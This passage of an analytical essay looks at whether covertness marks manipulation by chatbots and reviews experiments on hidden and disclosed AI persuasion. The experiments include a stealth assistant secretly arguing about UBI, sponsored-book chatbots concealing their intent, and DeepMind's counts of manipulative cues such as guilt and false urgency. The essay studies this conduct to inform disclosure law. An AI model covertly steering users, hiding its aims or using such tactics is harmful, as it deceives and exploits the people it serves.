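On several accounts, then, covertness is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The reply about reliable assumptions preserves part of the hidden-influence account, but to identify a hidden influence we now have to know what the person was entitled to assume as well as what they noticed. Australian lawyers face much the same problem with the word "covert". What a chatbot's user is entitled to assume depends largely on whether the operator presents the chatbot as impartial.

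### The publicity test

Another way to separate the teacher from the bribed officials is to ask whether an influence would still work if its target knew about it. Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person acting could not make the principle behind it public. He reasoned that if a plan can succeed only in secret, other people must have grounds for resisting it. But he noted that a plan that passes the test may still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide what they intend.

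Later philosophers adapted the idea. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required principles of justice to be ones that everybody could know were in force. Sunstein and Richard Thaler drew on Rawls in defending "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. They proposed that governments use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), asked whether reasonable people, including those who had believed the lie, would accept the excuse for it.

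AI companies now give their models similar guidance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats influence as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it or expects the person would be upset if they found out. It allows accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. In effect, it combines a publicity test with parts of the second and third accounts.

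OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, relied more on a list in its 2025 versions. It prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and its examples of steering included psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. If an operator has accepted money from a port company, the agenda it gives the assistant is not the assistant's own, so other rules in the document, such as those on honesty, would have to cover that case. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, so they are not evidence that the models always behave that way.

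The test gives different results depending on what "survive" means. If it means that the influence would still work once disclosed, Mike's guilt trip passes, because Janice already knows about it, while a surprise party fails. If it means that the influencer would be willing to disclose the method, a shameless manipulator would be willing to disclose almost anything, and a developer could train a model to be just as willing.

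The most useful version of the test is whether the target would have a reasonable objection on finding out. Most pupils would not mind learning how their teacher had planned the lesson, but the martini lover might well resent the friends who planted the articles, even while agreeing with them. Janice's objection doesn't depend on finding anything out, which illustrates Kant's point that openness proves very little. Deciding what is reasonable still takes judgement, since some people resent any attempt to change their minds and others enjoy flattery. But researchers can at least tell users what a chatbot was doing and then ask what they think of it.

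### Disclosing and being able to disclose

These philosophical tests and company norms mostly depend on whether someone *could* disclose an influence, whereas disclosure laws require people to disclose it. The woman who promotes free trade for Country D might willingly tell the party's leaders who is paying her if they asked, but she still commits the Australian offence if she conceals the payer or fails to disclose who it is.

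The difference can be justified because people who want to influence someone are poor judges of how their target would react. Nearly everyone who hides a sponsor can imagine an audience that wouldn't mind. Actual disclosure replaces this guess with a fact that an official can check. It also gives voters information they can use, which they don't get when disclosure is only hypothetical.

But a duty to disclose every influence that one could disclose would be absurd. The teacher would have to interrupt each lesson to explain her methods. It is often enough to announce a practice without announcing each use of it. Drivers know that police use unmarked cars, for example, but can't pick them out on the road. Anthropic takes a similar approach to operators' instructions. An operator may ask Claude to keep them confidential, but Claude isn't supposed to deny having any. That seems adequate for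 an instruction to be brief or to avoid discussing competitors. It isn't adequate for an instruction to favour the port lease, because a user who knows only that some instructions exist has no reason to suspect this one.

### When a rough sign is good enough

Some philosophers think no one will ever find a definition of manipulation. In a 2025 book discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that examples of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary around them. Sunstein also doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he still proposes a legal right against manipulation. He argues that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that a government should regulate.

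Instead of defining the wrong they want to prevent, legislators often rely on a proxy, an observable sign that stands in for it. To stop people from driving while unfit, for example, they set a limit for alcohol in the blood. A few people over the limit drive well, and many under it drive badly, but a police officer can measure alcohol at the roadside much more easily than unfitness.

Susser and colleagues similarly suggest examining the influencer's strategy, because it is hard to prove that an influence changed a particular person's decision. They would ask whether the influencer tried to conceal the strategy, whether it was meant to exploit a weakness, and how closely it targeted individuals. An investigator with access to an operator's instructions and test conversations could often answer those questions without knowing what went on in any user's mind.

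Covertness has one advantage over most proxies, because removing it also removes part of the wrong. Fooling a breath test makes the road no safer, but when an operator stops hiding its sponsor to comply with the law, users learn something that helps them judge the chatbot's advice.

A proxy may cover more innocent people when the consequences for them are mild. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 operators keep their instructions confidential, and 30 of these use them to mislead users. A rule against confidential instructions would cover all 30, along with 870 operators who have misled nobody. The burden on the 870 may be acceptable if the rule only requires each operator to publish a short notice, but the rule is plainly unjust if it carries a prison sentence. Narrowing it to undisclosed instructions to favour one side of a political question would spare most of the 870, because few of them would have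 such an instruction.

A proxy also has to keep working after people learn what it is, and it is doubtful that a rule about secrecy alone would. Klenk warns that a remedy for hidden influence, such as a disclaimer, may do nothing about other forms of manipulation. He also worries that defining manipulation as hidden influence shifts the burden to its victims, because governments may teach people to spot it instead of stopping those who do it.

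A proxy is therefore good enough for a legal rule if officials can observe it more reliably than the wrong itself, if the penalty is fair to the innocent people the rule will cover, and if other rules deal with the wrongdoers it misses. Covertness can meet these conditions when it triggers a duty to disclose who is behind a chatbot's political advice and what they told it to argue, provided that separate rules cover deception and open pressure. For a serious criminal offence, prosecutors should also have to prove that the secrecy hid something the listener was entitled to know.

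## What experiments show about hidden and declared persuasion

A duty of disclosure protects people only if they use what they learn. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that they do, as did Chief Justice Griffith, who reasoned that readers give an article more or less weight once they know its author. Researchers have now tested that assumption in conversations with chatbots, and the results depended a good deal on which fact they disclosed.

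### Four things a chatbot can hide

A chatbot that recommends leasing a port to a foreign company could hide at least four facts about itself.

| What it hides | What disclosure would tell the voter |
|---|---|
| That it is a machine | An AI system is writing these messages |
| Who is behind it | A port company pays the operator |
| What it aims at | It has instructions to win support for the lease |
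| How it works | It keeps mentioning lost jobs because that tends to win people over |

A speaker can disclose one of these facts without disclosing the others. The bot laws in California and North Dakota cover the first, and FARA and election disclaimers mainly cover the second. The notice "The port company pays for this chatbot to support the lease" would cover the second and third. Neither FARA nor election law requires anyone to explain the fourth, which is often what philosophers have in mind when they define manipulation as hidden influence.

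Experiments can measure how much disclosure changes people's minds, but they can't show whether hiding something was wrong. Deception can be wrong even when it convinces nobody, and Australia's targeted-person offence does not require the influence to succeed. Experiments are more useful for deciding whether to require disclosure labels, since a label that changes nothing may not be worthwhile.

### Eight weeks with a stealthy assistant

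*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a secret instruction in conditions close to everyday use. The researchers built a working AI assistant with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

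For the next eight weeks, a control group of 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant. Another 1,422 used one with a confidential instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The stealthy assistant was supposed to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then make its case in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each mention sounded forced. If a forced one came in the last paragraph of a reply, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

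Eight weeks with the stealthy assistant moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction it argued, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot on UBI. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points, while the stealthy assistant shifted it by about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from no effect in a study of this size.

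The effect was small partly because many people never received the message. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned UBI to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which raised that share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

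Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the smaller effect, though. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive the persuasion, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes didn't seem to move any further.

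The stealth group found the assistant slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it after the study. Each of these differences was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. During the eight weeks, however, they used and trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did.

### Dose and openness

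The stealthy assistant and the open chatbot differed in several ways besides openness, so we can't conclude from this that hidden persuasion is weak and open persuasion is strong.

| | Stealthy assistant | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Eight weeks of the user's own conversations | One conversation on a set topic |
| Share who encountered UBI | 60% | Everyone, by design |
| Median length of the sentences about UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
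| Rating as "trying to persuade", against the control group | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |

The people in the open conversation therefore received much more persuasion, and the study can't separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the openness. The conversation was also "open" only in the sense that the chatbot argued plainly enough for users to see what it was trying to achieve, which is different from announcing who had instructed it and why.

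A pilot study on the same platform suggests that the amount of exposure to the argument matters a lot. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, and gave people an incentive to discuss social media with it. Compared with an assistant that presented both sides, it moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the stealthy UBI assistant, even though it was supposed to keep its aim just as secret. The effect was still 0.10 after three weeks but was too small to detect after about nine. Hiding the aim evidently doesn't prevent persuasion when people discuss the subject the assistant is arguing about.

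In ordinary use, people seldom talk to chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On the researchers' own platform, 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections, and only 0.04% concerned abortion. The people who do bring up politics are likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. But half a percent of a popular chatbot's conversations is still a large number, and the researchers accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

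Some of the other limitations they list suggest the effect could be smaller in other settings, and others suggest it could be larger. They picked an easy topic and would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive one. Paying people to use the assistant also probably created more opportunities for persuasion than normal use would. But they told the assistant to be restrained, and they did not train the model to be more persuasive, which a determined company could do. Participants had used the assistant for only a month. They had also agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive material, so the persuasion wasn't completely secret.

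A company could get a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but users and outsiders would then be more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes, so an auditor could send a chatbot the same questions at intervals and watch for answers that become more political. This helps anyone who wants a rule against hidden advocacy, because an inspector could look for it without reading private conversations. However, the auditor might need many questions to catch an instruction that affects one conversation in thirty.

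### Open and covert interventions in elections

Research on foreign powers shows a similar pattern and has a similar problem. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Dov Levin counted 117 occasions between 1946 and 2000 when the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side in another country's election. He classified an intervention as overt if the average voter would have known about at least some of it, and as covert if not. In an analysis of 698 elections, overt interventions raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 5.4 percentage points. Covert ones raised it by about 2.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error for the two estimates overlap, so the real gap could be much smaller.

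Levin's own explanation is that great powers ask the party they want to help how voters would react, and intervene openly where the party expects voters to welcome it. In 1953 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, pressed the Americans for open support. In Thailand in 1969, the side the Americans were helping demanded secrecy because "A leak would destroy them". Covert interventions are therefore more common where voters would object, and they have to stay small enough to hide. For both reasons we would expect them to win fewer votes, even if secrecy itself had no effect on voters' judgement. A review of Levin's later book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, adds that it is extremely difficult to separate the effect of an intervention from everything else that influences voters.

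Many of these open interventions relied on promises or threats rather than argument. Levin recounts in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* that a few days before the Yugoslav election of 2000, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost power. Voters knew who was making the offer and why, but it was an inducement and gave them no new evidence about the candidates. In other cases, a great power's preferred candidate has benefited from public threats to cut off aid, which might count as coercive under Turnbull's formula however openly a government made them. Levin's figures show that foreign influence can be effective without being secret, but they don't compare how voters respond to the same government message with and without the government's name on it.

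### Labelling the machine

To find that out, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only what people know about it. In the simplest trials, they tell some participants that a machine wrote the message.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average the message raised support by 9.74 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference, and results were almost identical with the AI label and with no label, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

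The researchers suspect that the messages were hard to discredit because they relied on evidence and logic, which are credible whoever supplies them. The label "expert AI model" may also have been too flattering to serve as a warning. The data come from July 2024, and people's opinions of AI may well have changed since then.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested something closer to deception. Their 955 participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which used facts to argue against it. Half were told they were talking to an AI, and the other half were told their partner was an "expert". In the second group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

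Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither result depended significantly on whether the participants thought they were talking to a person. Dropout was higher in the "expert" group (47.5%) than in the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

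So concealing the machine did not help the persuader. The concealment could still have been harmful, because someone who confides in an "expert" may have good reason to mind that there was no expert. That might justify a law against bots that pose as people, even if the law had no effect on persuasion.

Other studies have found that an AI label does reduce persuasion. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. In another, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which. The studies may disagree partly because some ask people what they think of a message, and Gallegos and colleagues note that a high rating doesn't always go with a change of mind. More recently,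 *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concluded that its chatbots had succeeded even though people knew they were talking to a machine.

In the British experiment comparing kinds of chatbot disclosure, the AI label alone also left persuasion practically unchanged. Together, the trials suggest that such a label has little or no effect when the content consists of decent arguments.

### Naming the sponsor

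Foreign-influence law relies mainly on naming the principal. For state media, the evidence that this reduces persuasion is weak. *Questioning More* (Carter and Carter, 2021) found that exposure to material from the Russian state broadcaster RT moved Americans' views on foreign policy by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government paid for it. Carter and Carter argue that foreign propaganda works better on beliefs about foreign affairs than on beliefs about conditions at home, perhaps because people have less personal experience to check it against.

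Labels can also fail because people don't notice them. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reported a 2022 experiment with tags like the ones Twitter put on state-run accounts. The tags did not reduce belief in false claims, apparently because people rarely noticed them, but labels with a fact-check did. Earlier studies had found better results for state-media tags, and labels may affect behaviour in other ways. In *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark*, labels and a short media-literacy video made some groups less willing to "like" Russian propaganda.

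A chatbot can make a sponsor much easier to notice, but that may not be enough. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so a person who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

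| How participants found a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% |

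The warning and the label together lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw both were better at identifying the promoted books, but their average score was only 35.1%, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

The chatbots' methods help to explain this. The chatbots rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books, and added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Running down the other books was more closely associated with success than praising the sponsored one. The label revealed that somebody was paying to promote a book, but not that the chatbot would play down the rest. Of the four hidden facts, users knew the sponsor and the aim but not the method.

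The chatbots that hid their intent toned these techniques down. That made them harder to detect, but it also seems to explain much of their lower success rate. The stealthy UBI assistant had to make a similar trade-off. Secrecy appears to have weakened persuasion in both studies, because an argument usually has to be mild to go unnoticed. Hidden persuasion can still work, since the secretive bookseller succeeded at twice the rate expected by chance.

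### Warning people about the aim

Disclosing the aim has had larger effects in political conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and in the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's original view. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. Reading this reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, close to the halving in the British experiment when researchers disclosed the chatbot's intent and instructions.

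The second experiment also tested a more specific warning, which added that this chatbot had instructions to make the participant agree or disagree with a particular statement. It worked no better than the general warning. The two reduced attitude change by 3.5 and 3.2 points respectively, though with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them.

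This result doesn't fit the usual theory of disclosure well. If people used the information to weigh the arguments, learning the chatbot's actual instructions should help more than a remark about what chatbots in general can do. Perhaps the general warning had already put people on their guard, so the later, specific one added nothing. A public campaign might then work as well against political persuasion as a notice in every conversation, at least until people got used to it. But it would make people equally suspicious of a chatbot with no agenda. Participants' overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is somewhat reassuring.

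It is also unclear why a warning halved political persuasion but barely affected the choice of books. People who already hold an opinion may respond to a warning by keeping it, whereas someone looking for a novel may have no opinion to keep. If so, a warning might help a voter who has never thought about port leases less than one with a settled view on housing. People may also expect a shop to promote its products and see no reason to resist.

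Suspicion of a persuader can also keep people from correcting false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the model to persuade participants, without deceiving them, of the view that most academic economists share. Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the message added facts about the political donations or statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

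The strongest message reduced the correction by 28%, leaving most of it intact. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34.4% of the control group gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the message. Those who saw the message also wrote more and argued back more. This resembles the critical engagement that disclosure is supposed to encourage, but here it left more people with a mistaken belief.

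There is less evidence about explaining a system's methods. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, which made them less susceptible to persuasive AI. They also rated their AI literacy higher afterwards, but neither these ratings nor their trust in AI explained the effect. The researchers think the exercise may have changed how people respond to persuasion in ways that the questionnaires didn't detect. The exercise taught people how language models work in general, which is different from notifying a particular person that a chatbot is exploiting their fear of unemployment.

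### When persuasion survives disclosure

If a chatbot discloses its sponsor and aim but persuades people just as much as before, disclosure may have failed to protect them, or they may have been persuaded by good reasons, which are still good after they learn who is paying. The result fits both explanations, though people often treat the first as obvious. A drop in persuasion is just as ambiguous, since people may have seen through a bad argument or dismissed a good one.

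To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to vary the quality of the argument as well as the disclosure. They could test four versions of the port chatbot, citing either a real audit of the port company or an invented one, with or without a notice that the company pays for the chatbot to support the lease. Suppose that without the notice, each audit raises support for the lease by 10 points. The table shows three results they might get with the notice.

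| Real audit, with notice | Invented audit, with notice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 3 points | The notice helps people judge the evidence |
| 5 points | 5 points | The notice makes people distrust everything |
| 10 points | 10 points | The notice has no effect on persuasion |

In the last case, both original conclusions are correct. People had good reason to be persuaded by the real audit, and the notice did not protect them from the invented one. A trial that used only the real audit would measure 9 or 10 points in both the first and last cases and would not detect the most important difference between them.

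Most trials tested only one kind of content, but for some of them we can reasonably guess whether resisting the message would have helped people. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages before showing them to participants, and Boissin and colleagues' chatbot used evidence against beliefs that experts reject. It isn't much of a failure if people remain persuaded by such material after learning that it came from a machine. The 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found looks more like a loss than a protection. Orchinik and Rand's results are harder to classify because they chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They recommend further work on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

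The book experiment is the clearest case of disclosure failing. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better for the participants than the others. Good reasons therefore can't explain why more than half of the people who saw the label chose a sponsored book.

Most people who preferred their book to a dollar kept it even after the researchers told them everything, and a defender of the chatbot could add that a choice between two decent novels hardly matters. But in the labelled group, the share who preferred the book still fell by 5 percentage points after that explanation. These people already knew about the sponsorship, but the explanation also included the purpose of the experiment and that it was studying persuasion by AI. For some of them, this was reason enough to change their minds. This is roughly the reaction that the publicity test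 is meant to detect, and it would be useful for political trials to give people a chance to reconsider too.

The port experiment would benefit from one more version, in which a chatbot with no sponsor gives a balanced answer under the same general warning that Orchinik and Rand used. If the warning caused voters to learn less from this chatbot, that loss would have to count against any protection the warning gave them from the port company's chatbot.

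## What experiments show about false and manipulative content

A port company can disclose its sponsorship and its aim and still have its chatbot invent an audit. The criterion that applies to such cases is deception, which Australian law lists separately from covert conduct. A ban on deception would cover most of the persuasion that worries lawmakers if AI systems persuade people mainly with false claims. If true claims work just as well, much of that persuasion would remain lawful, and the ban would need a justification other than its effect on public opinion.

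### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to persuade each participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, over a third of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

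The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, with different training by OpenAI | 3.50 |
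| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The second and third rows show forms of post-training, which adapts a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. The gain from personal information was surprisingly small, given how much people worry about messages tailored to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues measured that gain against a baseline effect of 8.5 points without any tailoring.

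Models told to use facts were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values, apparently because they made more claims. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than ten when given other instructions. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

### Falsehood as a by-product

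The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. In those settings, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

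The study found little sign that the persuasion came from the false claims. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, which made it less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". According to Rand, a model that has to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones.

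The fabrication test was fairly weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. We can't infer much from it about a chatbot that makes up most of its evidence. Another training method raised accuracy by nearly five points without a detectable change in persuasion, so developers may not have to choose between accuracy and persuasiveness.

The Australian Code also requires intention or recklessness, so an inaccurate claim is not automatically a deception. But a developer could well be reckless if it knows from this research that training a model to persuade can make it less accurate, and still releases such a model without checking its claims.

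### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). According to Nature Asia, the 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the persuasion was open.

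In conversations about policy, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author, gave these figures to Science in Poland, which reports that the effects were about four times those of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that discussing a candidate's policies worked better than discussing their personality.

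As in the British study, evidence helped the chatbots persuade people. Scientific American reports that they became less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using it. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In the American experiment, the less accurate chatbot was also less persuasive, although the two chatbots addressed different voters.

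This gap appeared even though the chatbots had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Nobody intended the gap, so a law would have to penalise inaccurate claims, not just intentional deception, to cover it. Such a law would fall more heavily on one side of politics. A regulator could defend that if the fact-checking was sound, but many voters would suspect bias.

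### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. In experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about something neutral.

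The second experiment compared eight strategies. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes, but they increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and starting with small commitments increased them by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from combining all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they didn't sign.

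The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. With only eight strategies, and 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, whereas signing increased mostly among people who did.

This second group is a problem for a criterion based on deception. Someone who already opposes the port lease can sign a petition against it without acquiring any new belief. If a chatbot gets the signature by dwelling on how guilty the person will feel otherwise, a fact-check of the conversation may find no false claims. The participants were paid, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the effects might be much smaller for a stranger's unsolicited message or for a harder task.

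### How DeepMind measured manipulation

The Google DeepMind study examined manipulative tactics as well as their results. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each country, with 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. About a third of the participants read information cards, and the rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges.

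In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a measure such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition in public places. In the others, it recommended one of two invented investment funds or one of two invented food supplements. Participants rated their view on a 0–100 scale before and after. They could then act on it, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or by donating part of their bonus to a charity. The charities did not exist, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

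The researchers measured two things:

- *Propensity* measures the process. It is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, exaggerated appeals to fear, maligning another group, making people doubt those around them, making them doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.
- *Efficacy* measures the outcome. It is how often people strengthened their view, switched sides or acted as the model wanted, compared with people who read the cards.

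In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. The figure was 8.8% when it was given the same kind of goal but told not to deceive. The researchers did not measure this rate for finance or health.

The next table gives the efficacy results as odds ratios. The odds of a result are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't, and a ratio of 2 means those odds were twice as high after the conversation as after the cards. The first figure in each cell is for explicit instructions to manipulate and the second is for the other instructions.

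| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Agreed to a petition or an advice session | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The cards were one-sided too, so the ratios measure how much a conversation adds beyond the effect of a one-sided card. A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the model influenced nobody. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the low ratios for health. The model's built-in caution about medical topics may also contribute.

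The model's goal was covert under both sets of instructions, so the study has no group in which it openly argued for the same side. Even without instructions to manipulate, the model was arguing for one side, yet people in the policy studies rated it 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective. The Australian definition includes deception about intentions, so an operator who used the model this way might be deceiving people despite telling it not to.

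In simulated conversations, with a second model playing the participant, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was explicitly told to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, and 1.9% when it was asked to help the participant decide. A developer can apparently get a fair amount of manipulation just by giving a model a side to argue for.

### More manipulation, similar results

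In the policy studies, giving the model explicit instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. Among people who initially disagreed with the model or the cards, about 49% switched sides when the model had those instructions, 46% when it didn't, and 31% when they read cards instead. Among all participants, about 40% agreed to sign the petition when the model had the instructions, 39% when it didn't, and 34% when they read cards.

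Manipulation instructions worked better on one outcome in finance and two in health. Nobody counted the cues in those cases, so we don't know whether the cues were the reason.

Results varied by cue. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

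*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also supports the general finding. In its experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The scores that four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion gave the conversations did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which a hidden aim alone steered people towards harmful choices nearly as well as explicit psychological tactics did.

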